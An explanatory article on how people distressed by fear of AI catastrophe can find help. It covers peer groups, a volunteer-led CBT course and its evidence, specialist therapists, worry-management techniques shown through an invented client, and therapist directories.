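One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives almost the opposite advice to "action is the antidote". The writer says that people who are cramming knowledge about AI because they are stressed should stop, and leave direct responsibility for alignment research to others. They can still help, for example by supporting researchers, but they should first solve the problem of being human. The writer also warns that working on alignment doesn't excuse anyone from ordinary duties.

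A reader objected that the people who matter most may be those who get AI companies to stop, since researchers might not solve alignment in time. The advice would still apply if the most important work were political. A frightened person isn't obliged to take the most stressful job available, and may not be very good at it.

A capable person could use the advice as an excuse to avoid useful work. She could ask herself on a calm day whether she would still want the job if it did nothing for her fear. If she would, she has a reason to take it that will still hold in weeks when it makes her more anxious. Before starting, she could write down when she will stop work each day, which friendships outside the field she means to keep and what early signs of burnout would make her cut back, and show the list to her manager. If the signs appear anyway, her options short of leaving include a less exposed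 role, a few weeks off, therapy or one of the CBT groups for people in the field. Greenberg's respondents were especially likely to name therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as the most helpful things they had tried.

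## Peer support groups and community resources

Friends who think AI is harmless can comfort someone who is frightened of it, but they don't share the fear. Peer support comes from people with the same trouble who aren't acting as clinicians, so nobody has to defend the belief before talking about the fear. *Knowing too much alone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people in AI safety need "support that doesn't need an hour of onboarding first" rather than more urging to seek help. The essay argues by analogy and offers no data. As an example of the problem, a policy researcher might spend most of her first therapy session explaining why anyone thinks software could kill people, then go home wondering whether the therapist took the explanation for a symptom.

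Peers can also reassure people about how they are reacting. According to *Feelings about the end of the world*, people find it harder to come to terms with the danger when they feel alone in doing so, and effective altruists are unusually likely to worry that their reaction is the "wrong" one. Someone who feels numb may stop worrying about it after meeting others who feel the same way.

Peers lack a therapist's training and distance. They usually can't tell whether a friend's sleeplessness comes from fear or from a depression that needs treatment. They have no professional duty of confidentiality, and in a field as small as AI safety, they may later interview that friend for a job. One effective altruist valued having a therapist outside the movement because it felt safer to examine their feelings honestly with someone outside it.

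### Lists, circles and gatherings

The compilation by Scammell and DivineMango is a guide to the community's writing, not a support group. Besides essays, it covers practices such as meditation and deliberate grieving, and it lists eight therapists, twelve coaches and a facilitator who offered to help AI safety teams talk through their fears. It also has an entry for "Dark Arts", such as deliberately believing something untrue, which it doesn't recommend for everyone. This seems to conflict with Ruby's warning to stay in touch with reality. One reader wanted the list arranged by problem, so that people could find the two posts that fitted their own. Forum writers still linked to the compilation in August 2026, but its compilers last revised it in April 2023, so the essays are now more useful than the prices and contact details.

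Some help comes from strangers on forums. When a LessWrong user was worried that AI might cause mass suffering, a doctoral student in clinical psychology who had recovered from the same fear offered to talk privately. The student told the user not to worry about causing harm by describing the fear, because the student had probably read most of the same material already. This reassurance matters because people with that fear may keep quiet to avoid passing it on. However, this kind of help depends on one person's time and goodwill, and nobody supervises the conversation.

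Small circles, such as AI Feelings Circle, have more structure. It is a free, hour-long online meeting of three to nine people, held every second Saturday. In each of two rounds, everyone may speak without interruption for a set time, tracked by a moderator. People can use an alias or come only to listen. Debate isn't allowed, but people are equally welcome whether they like AI or dread it.

Undenial Club, a monthly discussion group, also excludes debate, but it assumes that AI may well cut its members' lives short. Its organiser compares the experts' warnings to a terminal cancer diagnosis and wants members to work through the emotions that follow, especially denial.

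Campaign groups offer company too. PauseAI has hosted a peer group on its Discord server, led by someone trained in peer support. Another event there, *Heaven, Hell, and Mechanics*, drew 20 people to hear a speaker who had struggled with fear of extinction, felt much better, and wanted to share the "map" they wished they had had earlier. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) reported on a picnic where people from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups shared their anxieties and discussed how to prevent the collapse of civilisation. Groups with a practical purpose may also help as a side effect. A forum commenter who had worked in another safety-critical industry recalled no longer feeling alone with a difficult safety issue after regular meetings with people at other organisations who faced the same technical problems.

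Secular Solstice, the winter gathering where Duleba spoke about grieving for her children, gives people a chance to mourn together. At the Bay Area event in December 2022, a reader performed Lewis's passage about the atomic bomb. Speyer's Solstice speech, *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, lets people grieve without first agreeing on the odds of survival. He argues that if humanity's odds are as tiny as some people think, it is as misguided to dwell on how wonderful survival would be as to pay a mugger who promises you a utopia. He then asks whether the odds are really that low, given how much nobody knows, and presents Yudkowsky's "dignity" as "just… an option" that he isn't sure he endorses.

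Of these, the campaign groups are the most likely to be active in late 2026. *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory updated in March, rates PauseAI "very active". AI Feelings Circle was inviting newcomers in October 2025, but it relies on one host's free time. It is unclear whether it or Undenial Club still meets, so it would be sensible to write to the host first. The best-organised programme, the CBT Lab, took applications until 5 October for a cohort that runs through the winter.

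### Loneliness in Australia and New Zealand

People who live far from the main hubs have fewer of these options. An organiser who supports AI safety work in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people about what held them back, then used their answers to write a survey. Of the 37 people who took it, 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to.

Thirty-six people answered a question about how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. Two said always, 12 often, 12 sometimes, seven rarely and three never. In total, 72% had felt this way at least sometimes, and 83% had at least sometimes felt self-doubt, low confidence or fear of failure.

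These figures are striking but hard to interpret. The organiser didn't survey people in other careers, who might be just as lonely, and the question wasn't about fear of AI. The respondents were also more troubled by practical problems than by isolation. They rated obstacles on a scale from 0 to 5, giving the lack of well-paid local jobs 3.11, the lack of mentors 3.03 and the lack of local networks 2.33. A support group could make an unemployed researcher less lonely without addressing the main complaint, the lack of well-paid local jobs.

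The organiser began exploring shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, which would give people colleagues as well as company. A commenter who had lived for about three years with little or no local community recommended that people with nobody nearby hold a monthly video call with the same few people. The commenter called online contact "a heck of a lot better than nothing", but thought meeting in person was much better.

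### A CBT course led by volunteers

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch non-profit founded in 2023, runs the CBT Lab, an online course for people it calls "ambitious altruists". It isn't specifically for AI risk distress. Participants have included AI safety researchers and people working on poverty and other causes, and about a third have been students. For the winter 2026–27 cohort, staff planned to make the AI safety field one of their main recruitment targets.

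According to Rethink Wellbeing (2026), each group has four to six members and a volunteer leader trained by the organisation. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Groups meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and again in week 12. Between sessions, members read a workbook that draws on CBT, ACT and mindfulness, and practise its techniques. In the sessions, they review the techniques, compare how the practice went and hold each other to their plans. For example, a researcher who can't stop thinking about work might agree to finish at seven on three evenings, then tell the group the next week what happened.

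The course takes four to five hours a week. It is free, apart from a deposit of up to $200 that members get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. Rethink Wellbeing quotes a doctoral student in technical AI safety who said the techniques had helped with difficult emotions and with a "very scary" career decision.

For *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (2026), Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues followed 218 people across three annual cohorts. Some of the researchers work for Rethink Wellbeing. The table gives average depression scores on a 24-point questionnaire and the average fall in anxiety on a 21-point questionnaire.

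| Cohort | Depression, week 0 to week 12 | Fall in anxiety | Sessions attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 to 6.8 | 1.8 points (could be chance) | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.9 to 7.3 | 1.2 points (could be chance) | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.6 to 6.2 | 2.1 points | 90% |

The average participant had mild depressive symptoms at the start, and these eased somewhat by the end. The before-and-after effect size on a combined measure of symptoms was about 0.5 in every cohort. That consistency and the attendance are encouraging, but none of the cohorts had an untreated group, so it is unclear how much participants would have improved anyway.

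In 2024 the researchers also compared three versions of the course. Participants chose the standard version, one with far fewer meetings, or one based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. People in the version with fewer meetings attended only 51% of them, but the three groups' outcomes did not reliably differ. The weekly meetings may add little to the workbook, or most people might have recovered without either. The study could also have missed a modest benefit from weekly meetings, since each version had only 37 to 57 people.

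### Where the extra working hours come from

Staff at Rethink Wellbeing say the free course can add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. That would be a large gain, so their calculation is worth examining.

After the first course, in 2023, Rethink Wellbeing estimated a gain of about nine hours a week among 42 people. Roughly half came from longer working hours and half from participants' ratings of how productive those hours were. Its *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* breaks down the 2024 gain of about eight hours. Participants reported working 2.7 hours more each week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours without measuring what they produced.

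The 2024 figure also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started. Eight dropped out and three skipped the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average gain for everyone who started was about 6.4 hours.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. In 2023 the organisation planned a randomised trial of about 150 people for 2024. Instead it ran the comparison of self-chosen versions, registered as *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*. That study was "controlled" only in that it compared versions of the course with one another. In its 2026 call for applications, the organisation says its results aren't causal estimates.

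Its advertising isn't always so careful. An invitation to universities, *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, promises those outcomes and six to eight extra hours a week. Kuhlmeier and colleagues call similar results "preliminary observational evidence" and warn against treating them as proof of equivalence. Someone with mild symptoms loses little by trying the course, but someone with severe depression shouldn't choose it over a therapist because of that title.

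### What trials of peer support have found

Researchers have tested peer support for other problems, such as depression, in randomised trials. In 2011 Paul Pfeiffer and colleagues combined seven of these depression trials, with 869 participants, that compared peer support with usual care. The average effect size in favour of peer support was 0.59, which would leave the typical participant less depressed than about 72% of those who had usual care. The trials varied a lot, so the true average could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.0. Another seven trials, with 301 participants, compared peer support with group CBT and found no clear difference, though they were too small to rule out a modest advantage for either.

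A later review, by Natasha Lyons and colleagues in 2021, was less positive. They examined eight trials of group peer support, with 2,131 participants who had various mental health conditions. They found a small improvement in participants' overall sense of recovery, but no clear effect on symptoms, or on hope when analysed separately. Most of the trials had weaknesses in their design or reporting.

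These results make it plausible that a well-run group would help someone distressed by AI, especially if she is mainly lonely. But a depressed person in a peer group can meet someone who has recovered, and such a person is harder to find when the threat causing the distress is still there. The nearest equivalent is someone who still believes in the risk but has learned to cope with it.

### When talking makes the fear worse

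Psychologists use the term "co-rumination" for repeatedly discussing the same problem with another person, speculating about it and dwelling on how bad it feels. A 2007 study by Amanda Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start became closer to their friends, but also more depressed and anxious. Boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends without becoming more depressed or anxious. Girls who were already depressed or anxious also went on to co-ruminate more, so co-rumination and distress may reinforce each other.

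The study was about children's friendships, so it doesn't show how often this happens among adults who discuss extinction, but it suggests why a harmful group could be hard to recognise. Friends who meet every week to go through the worst AI news may grow closer even as their sleep gets worse, and they would probably say the group was good for them.

Fear can also spread without any new argument. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes a friend of the writer for whom the risk "only really clicked" while talking to someone in a similar family situation who reacted strongly. The conversation might have helped the friend grasp the risk, but another parent's fear is not evidence about AI.

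A group can guard against rumination by limiting the time it spends on fear. Members can take turns talking for half an hour in total, then each name one thing they will do before the next meeting, which moves the conversation toward action. Timed turns alone don't prevent rumination, because a member can describe the same nightmare at every meeting. Members can also rate their mood before a meeting and again the next morning, when the immediate comfort of company has worn off.

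### Pressure to work and to believe

Groups of dedicated people can make exhaustion look admirable. The compilation by Scammell and DivineMango links to essays on "heroic responsibility", the idea that people should take responsibility for an outcome even when others caused it. The compilers thought the idea might help readers who felt helpless, but warned that it could crush others. One commenter had tried to live by it, with encouragement from the people around them. They came to fear that they might be personally responsible for destroying the world, for instance by starting conversations that sped up AI, and to see themselves as partly demonic. Another reader replied that most people could keep enough perspective to avoid this. That may be so, but people who already feel guilty are the most likely to take the idea literally, and praise from friends will make it harder for them to stop.

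Even a course meant to relieve this pressure can add to it. A reader asked Rethink Wellbeing whether advertising extra hours would make participants feel they had to produce them. In reply, a colleague quoted an earlier comment by Sam Bernecker, who managed the programme. She had written that effective altruists sometimes don't feel they deserve to look after themselves, and that talking about productivity gets people to sign up. Once they join, she said, the course tries to make their self-worth depend less on productivity. This approach is reasonable if a participant who ends up happily working fewer hours is considered a success, though that person would count as a loss in the organisation's calculation of hours.

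Beliefs can also become a condition of belonging. Undenial Club asks members to take the experts at their word, but one of the two experts it cites is Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction within twenty years at 10%. A doctor who gave a patient a 90% chance of surviving wouldn't call the illness terminal. A member who pointed this out would break the group's rule against debate, and because the group is devoted to overcoming denial, the others might take the member's doubts as a symptom of it. AI Feelings Circle avoids this problem by welcoming every view. Groups that share a belief could tell members that they may change their minds and keep coming.

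Rethink Wellbeing presents it as good news that one in five of its 2024 participants felt more committed to effective altruism afterwards and none felt less committed. But some people recover by leaving a movement, at least for a while. A frightened person is better protected if some of her friends would still want to see her after she lowered her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe or quit her job.

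### Noticing when someone is in danger

The most serious failure would be to miss a member who is thinking of suicide. In a group that talks about death every month, members may hear a remark such as "I don't expect to be here next year" as a forecast about AI. Rethink Wellbeing excludes people who are in acute crisis or who rate their own social skills as very poor, and it asks applicants to sign a statement that they aren't in crisis. This screening protects an eight-week course led by volunteers, but people can deteriorate after signing, and those it turns away still need help elsewhere.

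PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* sets rules for the group's events and online channels. A named contact receives concerns, and anyone who sees an immediate danger calls the emergency services first. A local organiser who hears something worrying should stop running the event and listen, ask open questions, and avoid promising complete secrecy. The organiser then writes down what the person said, within the hour if possible, and sends it to the named contact, who can refer the person to a crisis line or other outside help. Event organisers must also set aside a quiet room.

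Much of the protocol covers harassment and child protection. It doesn't mention suicide, so a volunteer who follows it may still not know what to ask a member who seems suicidal. A small group with no rules could start by agreeing who will stay with a distressed member after the call ends and keeping local crisis numbers at hand. If someone's remark could mean they want to die, another member should ask them directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. If they say yes or won't answer, the group should stop discussing AI, make sure the person isn't left alone, and contact a crisis line or emergency services immediately.

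## Therapists who specialise in existential risk

A therapist who specialises in existential risk already understands AI risk, as a peer group does, but can also diagnose and treat people. There are few such therapists, and they mainly treat people who work on AI safety or belong to the effective altruism community. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether clients do better with a specialist than with another therapist. The evidence comes from therapists' reports about their clients and clients' written accounts of their sessions.

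### What specialists see in their clients

The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov (2023), in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, describes six patterns among the people he treats, each with a short portrait. In one, Bella, an anxious person who has recently become interested in AI safety, learns that nobody knows for sure how to align very powerful AI, or how long there is to find out. The uncertainty makes her more anxious. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her anxiety even worse, and she feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

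If Bella was anxious before she heard of AI risk, her therapist may be partly right, because the way she handles uncertainty probably needs treatment however dangerous AI is. But it is a mistake to treat her belief as the problem. She and her therapist can't settle whether AI is dangerous, and her anxiety goes untreated while they argue about it.

The other portraits are less about fear. Alex quits his job at an anti-ageing start-up because he thinks AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway, and he wonders whether to bother flossing. Chang, a researcher who lives far from any AI safety hub, follows the field all day and comes home from his aunt's birthday party feeling that his family don't understand. Dmitry, a student, works until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. Ezra is almost too intimidated to apply for jobs in the field, and when he does, everyone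 rejects him. Francesca, an academic, finds the arguments for existential risk solid but doubts herself because eminent scientists dismiss them.

Most therapists have met someone like Dmitry or Ezra. One reader with no connection to AI safety claimed to have all six problems and asked whether they were specific to the field. Ivanov replied that they weren't, but that he saw them far more often in his AI safety clients than in his others. This is one therapist's impression, based on people who chose to see him. Another reader, a parent, pointed out that people outside the field suffer too. The parent had learned how serious the threat might be only after having a second child, and couldn't stop feeling responsible for what the children might go through.

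In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez told Greenberg about a typical sequence described to her by a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Some clients are excited at first, as Rodriguez was. Then they can slip into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They are always on guard, compulsively monitor news sites and X, and feel that too little time is left to slow down. Burnout and hopelessness may follow. Clients also feel cut off from friends and relatives who think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. Some drift away from close friends in the field because a disagreement, such as whether to work at OpenAI, can feel like an accusation of helping to end the world.

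This sequence may be less common than it seems to therapists, who rarely meet the people who get over the early alarm by themselves. Reports of strain also come from outside private practice. In September 2026 the Electronic Times, a South Korean newspaper, cited a Financial Times report that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, had taken leave because of psychological difficulties.

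### Why some clients want a specialist

A LessWrong user called Whestler, who was having "a particularly bad time", saw a therapist twice and got only blank looks when trying to explain the problem. Whestler finds it hard to talk to strangers about feelings, and booking the sessions had taken a lot of energy. The therapist was so unresponsive that Whestler would have found it easier to talk to a stranger at a party. This may have had little to do with AI, since a therapist who can't put a new client at ease would probably also have struggled to help with a more familiar problem, such as a divorce.

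Other clients say their therapists understood them but disapproved. Emily Jennings, a trustee of the Mental Health Navigator, a charity that grew out of the effective altruism community, reported that six people had commented in a survey that it was hard to find a therapist they could trust or who accepted their values. Some therapists, for example, treated the wish to do as much good as possible as a sign of illness. The therapists may sometimes have had a point, because a client who can't stop working may describe the problem as one of their values.

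A reader asked Ivanov how to find a therapist who wouldn't mistake talk of existential risk for paranoia. Someone replied that the subject had become so mainstream that a therapist who suspected paranoia mainly because a client raised it was "just a very bad professional". That answer is more convincing now than it was in 2023 because, since Coxon's warning, therapists are much more likely to have heard the idea from the news, and perhaps from other clients. However, a therapist can know that some experts fear extinction without knowing what it is like to work beside them.

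### How a therapist can leave the belief alone

Greenberg warns that asking people to weigh the evidence tends to backfire when they already know the arguments. A therapist can instead treat the worry and leave open how large the risk is. The methods below come from ordinary treatment for chronic worry. Researchers have tested them on other fears, but not on fear of AI risk.

Marta is an invented client, based on problems that specialists describe. She is 36, works on AI policy for the government and has a seven-year-old son. She puts the chance of extinction at 25%. She checks her phone about fifty times a day, wakes at three most nights, and has given up swimming and seeing friends. At the first session, the therapist asks whether she has thought about suicide, how much she drinks and how long her mood has been low. Then the therapist asks, "Suppose your 25% is right. What would you like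 to be different by Easter?" Marta wants to sleep, to read to her son without reaching for her phone, and to stop having the same thoughts for hours, all of which are possible even if AI becomes no safer.

**Separating the risk from the worry.** Marta's worry is something she does, separate from the disputed risk itself. It is a chain of "what if" questions that usually starts at about nine in the evening. For a week, she notes how long she worries each day and what she decides as a result. She records 17 hours and one decision, which was to email a colleague. Her estimate of the risk may be reasonable, but she didn't need 17 hours to decide on that email. Whestler had also noticed the difference, feeling better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, without any change in belief.

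**Finding what keeps the worry going.** Marta and the therapist draw what happens on a typical evening. She wonders whether she has missed something, checks her phone, finds either nothing or something new to worry about, and goes to bed more alert than before. She sleeps badly and is jumpier the next day. When the therapist asks what would happen if she stopped checking, she says, "It would catch me off guard." Rodriguez suspected that many people feel this way, because watching a danger approach can seem safer than losing sight of it. Greenberg agreed and recalled people constantly following the news early in the Covid pandemic.

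Marta can test this. Her job requires her to follow AI, so she can't give up the news, but she can read it at ten each morning and leave it alone after work. She predicts that within a week she will miss at least two things she needed to act on that same evening. She misses none. The experiment would be just as useful if AI were as dangerous as she fears, because it tests her beliefs about checking the news, not about AI.

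In 1983 the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and his colleagues described a method for postponing worry, in which people save their worrying for the same half-hour each day, in the same place. Marta chooses a kitchen chair at a quarter past six, well before bedtime. When a worry comes at another time, she writes a few words in a notebook and returns to what she was doing.

At a quarter past six, she sorts the entries. "The consultation closes on Friday and I haven't drafted our response" is a problem she can solve, so she decides on the next step. "What if the next model escapes for good?" isn't something she can settle tonight, so she lets herself think about it until the timer rings, and then she makes dinner. She only has to put the thought off. Trying to ban it altogether is likely to go wrong, because people who try not to think about something often think about it more.

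**Practising uncertainty.** The Canadian psychologist Michel Dugas and his colleagues found that people who worry a great deal often can't bear uncertainty, even about small things. They check, ask for reassurance or over-prepare to make the doubt go away. The researchers' therapy has people leave things uncertain on purpose, starting with easy ones, and compare what they feared with what happened.

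| What she does | What she predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a routine email without rereading it | "There'll be a mistake and my manager will notice." | There is a typo, and nobody mentions it |
| Talks to a colleague about AI without asking if he thinks they'll be all right | "I won't be able to leave it there." | The urge to ask fades by lunch |
| Leaves the news of a new model until morning | "I'll lie awake all night." | She lies awake for 40 minutes |
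| Books a holiday for August | "I'll feel as if I'm pretending." | She does, for a day or two |

People who do these exercises for everyday worries also learn that things usually turn out fine. Marta can't learn that about extinction, and the therapist shouldn't hint that she will, but she can learn that she is able to get on with her evening without knowing. Bella, who was tormented by not knowing whether she had one year or five, might have gained more from this than from discussing whether her fear was rational.

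**Treating sleep and low mood.** A therapist might well begin with Marta's sleep, since tired people find it harder to stop worrying. She gets up at the same time every day, including weekends, and charges her phone in the kitchen. If she has been awake for what feels like twenty minutes, she gets out of bed and does something dull until she is sleepy. For her mood, she schedules swimming and time with one friend each week, and goes whether or not she feels like it. If she is still low most of the day after a couple of weeks, the therapist checks for depression, which may need separate treatment.

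**Returning to values.** Once Marta has a few free evenings, she needs something to do with them other than worry. ACT exercises like the bedtime story one would suit her. She may also respond to courage, which Greenberg thinks inspires some people more than acceptance does. He pictures a warrior whose whole people may be wiped out, and who fights better if he isn't terrified. When Marta feels guilty for leaving work at six, the therapist can ask her a question Greenberg suggests. If guilt is an alarm that sounds when people break a moral rule, which rule has she broken? She may find she wouldn't demand an 80-hour week of anyone else.

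If all this goes well, Marta still puts the risk at 25% when Easter comes. She reads the news once a day, sleeps through most nights and has a bad evening whenever a company announces a new model. A real client might improve less, or not at all.

Clients who know a lot about AI can also avoid these exercises by talking about it instead. Marta could easily spend a session explaining export controls, and a therapist who finds the subject fascinating might let her. 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, an earlier interview with a therapist, has sections on over-intellectualising as a risk and on exposure therapy.

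### Where neutrality runs out

Marta will eventually ask whether her therapist thinks she is right about AI risk. An evasive answer would damage her trust, but the therapist could honestly say, "I don't know. Serious people disagree, and I can help you sleep either way."

Some decisions depend on the size of the risk. If Marta wants to cash in her pension or decide against a second child, the therapist can't treat her 25% estimate as irrelevant. The therapist doesn't have to supply a better figure, but can ask how she reached hers, what she would do if it were 5%, and whether she would make the same choice after a good night's sleep.

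Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, so believing this is not a symptom of psychosis. But a therapist has to notice when a client believes that a particular model has chosen them to prevent extinction and is sending them private signals, which may well be a symptom. Someone can hold both beliefs, and a specialist who hears about doom all day might not notice when a client with the first belief develops the second.

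### Supply and demand

Three directories cover this small market, or soon will. One began in October 2019 as a pilot called the EA Mental Health Navigator. It combined a list of recommended therapists with a volunteer who searched for help that suited a person's needs, location and insurance (Mental Health Navigator, 2025). The advice service closed permanently in early 2024. Most of its volunteers had left for new jobs, and the charity couldn't afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement. The list of therapists and coaches is still available on a separate website. It had 92 entries in 2023 and, according to a coach, 80 in 2026. The Mental Health Navigator reported that about 141 people viewed the list each month in 2023.

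The Psychiat-List is a few months older and dates from January 2019. Readers kept asking the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander to recommend someone, and he felt that recommending his own practice would be a conflict of interest. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), he mostly copied a friend's list of professionals that members of the rationalist community had had good experiences with. The list was short at first and mainly covered the San Francisco Bay Area, and he asked readers to help extend it.

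A recommendation on either list shows that somebody in the community liked the therapist, who may never have treated distress about AI risk. *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist*, an older guide, named only two therapists whose clients came mainly from effective altruism. Therapists on general directories sometimes list every problem they are familiar with, including ones they have no training in, so readers may want to ask how many clients with AI risk distress they have seen.

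The newest project is the Frontier Therapist Network, which a clinician who posts as Ramaiz announced in early December in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (2026). Licensed clinicians can take two free online classes on 2 and 9 January 2027, and Ramaiz will then publish a directory of those who finish. Ramaiz hopes to run a new course every month and especially wants therapists in California, New York and London, though clinicians anywhere may join. Clients can nominate a therapist they already like, which seems a sensible way to find people who are good at therapy and then teach them about AI.

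Two classes are enough to help a therapist follow what a client says about AI risk, but hardly enough to make a specialist. JTSN's *Our Program* describes a programme with a similar purpose for American therapists who treat journalists. It is also free and teaches therapists about the culture of the job, but it accepts only therapists already experienced in treating trauma. Clients who use the new AI directory would need to check a therapist's experience themselves.

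Accounts differ on whether there are too few therapists. The Mental Health Navigator heard from effective altruists who struggled to find a therapist who was good, took their insurance or had room for new clients. Whestler had ruled out most of the therapists who looked better because they had no appointments. Someone who looked in the AI safety field found the existing lists not very helpful. But a professional coach who had been active in effective altruism for a decade wrote in 2026 that nearly five years of coaching had brought perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community outside its conferences, and that fewer than half of these became clients. The coach concluded that there was plenty of help and that the people who needed it weren't asking for it.

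Both accounts could be true. A coach with open appointments can't help someone who needs treatment for depression, or whose insurance pays only for licensed therapists. Many American therapists can treat only people in states where they are licensed, so a long international list may include nobody suitable for a particular client. The coach also admits to doing little to attract clients. Losing the Navigator's volunteers may have mattered more than losing a few names from its list, because people look for help when they are least able to make many phone calls.

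Employers could do some of the searching for therapists instead. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for offering people structured therapy before they are in trouble. It roughly estimates that $300,000 would pay for this and several other measures. If all of that went on therapy at $200 a session, it would buy twelve sessions each for 125 people, about a ninth of the 1,100 full-time workers in the 2025 estimate. That would help those who are struggling most but couldn't cover everyone.

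### Should the therapist share the client's belief?

When Whestler asked for advice on LessWrong, one person recommended a therapist or coach from the community, because "it's easier when you don't have to doompill your psychological support person". Another replied that therapists can teach better habits of thought but are unlikely to say anything competent about AI doom. Jennings's survey had no question about this, but a few respondents brought it up, and they were split too. Three implied that they needed a therapist aligned with effective altruism, and a fourth said so outright. One cared only whether the therapist was good at listening and working through problems, and one thought an outsider's view would help.

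The best argument for a therapist sharing a client's beliefs about AI risk is that clients talk more freely to someone they trust. In 2018, Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies of therapy for a wide range of problems and found a correlation of about 0.28 between how well client and therapist worked together and how much the client improved. This accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in results. Some of the correlation may arise because clients who are getting better tend to like their therapists. The finding also concerns trust and agreement on the work, which a client could have with a therapist who thinks AI is overrated.

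Sharing a client's beliefs about AI risk has drawbacks for a therapist. A therapist who puts extinction at 80% may be distressed at the same time as a client, and may take it for denial if she lowers her own estimate to 10%. A therapist who agrees with a client's view of the world may also be slower to question how she lives. Ivanov, a psychotherapist and independent AI governance researcher, is at least open about his position. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a dialogue between Meindertsma and Ivanov, both men tell readers that they are "AI doomers" and see the psychology from that side.

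Therapists who also work in their clients' field can face practical problems. A therapist who does research on AI policy might apply for a grant that a client helps to award, review a paper by her closest colleague, or speak about clients like her at a conference she attends. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to avoid a second relationship with a client if it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or harm the client. The code doesn't forbid every overlap, and some are hard to avoid in a small community. A therapist who depends on the community for a living may also hesitate to suggest that a client would be happier outside it.

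Therapists probably need to understand a client's beliefs about AI risk more than they need to share them. Psychologists on cancer wards can help patients without having cancer themselves or agreeing with them about their odds of survival, but they need to know what a scan is and stay calm when a patient talks about dying. After years of running a service for the effective altruism community, the Mental Health Navigator now similarly cautions against putting too much emphasis on whether help is specific to that community.

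Marta could ask a therapist two questions before committing. The first is how the therapist would help someone whose fear might be justified. A promise to correct her thinking would be a bad sign. The second is what the therapist would say if she came in one day having decided that the risk was only 2%. A therapist who would be alarmed by that is too invested in her being afraid. If, after four or five sessions, she still spends most of each one explaining or defending her beliefs, she should say so, and change therapists if it continues.

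## Mainstream mental-health services and climate-aware therapists

Most people who are frightened of AI will never meet a specialist in existential risk. Those who seek help will probably go to a GP or a local therapist with a free appointment. They could also try a climate-aware therapist, who treats distress about climate change as a response to a real threat. Climate-aware therapists are far more common than AI specialists.

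### What clinicians say they are seeing

On 1 October 2026, three weeks after Coxon's warning, The New York Times reported that fears about AI had become a regular topic at work for Candice Thompson, a psychotherapist in Silicon Valley. Coleman quotes her telling the newspaper that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that even clients outside the technology industry felt it. Coleman also quotes Mark Wilkes, a therapist who calls the feeling "techistential dread" and likens it to vertigo.

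"Existential threat" here may mean extinction, or the loss of a career or a sense of purpose. In an interview seven weeks later for *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI* (Mousicos, 2026), Thompson talked about employees whose companies had abruptly become AI companies, and the pressure to keep a job. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, hears people ask "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. A reporter could fairly say that all these people have "AI anxiety", though only some may fear for their lives.

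Clinicians' impressions can't show how common these fears are. Thompson's clients include founders, executives and workers in the technology industry, so she probably hears about AI more than most therapists. Therapists may also remember striking conversations better than routine ones, and clients tend to talk about whatever is in the news.

The closest thing to a count of these clients comes from a September 2025 survey of 2,980 members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP, 2025), in which 22% said that more of their clients were worrying about losing jobs to AI. The published results include no figure for fear of catastrophe, and the survey took place a year before Coxon's warning. The 22% is also a share of therapists, so it doesn't show how many clients were worried or how much that number had grown.

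Many therapists can encounter a problem even if few clients have it. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that 54% of therapists in Germany had seen clients with environmental concerns in the past year. If each therapist saw 40 clients a year and 2% of all clients raised such concerns, about 55% of therapists would see at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Similarly, if half of all therapists reported seeing a client who feared extinction from AI, the proportion of clients with that fear could be only about 2%.

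In April 2026, 53% of 2,201 American adults said they were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026). More people (62%) were anxious about paying their bills. The poll doesn't show how common distress about AI risk is among mental-health patients, because the question covered every kind of worry about technology and only 28% of respondents had talked to a mental-health professional in the past year.

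No professional body appears to have published guidance on treating people who fear an AI catastrophe. Publications on AI from these bodies mostly concern people who use it, rather than people distressed by AI risk. For example, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 practitioners about clients who turn to chatbots for support. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) is about psychological harm that AI causes its users.

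### Advice for the public

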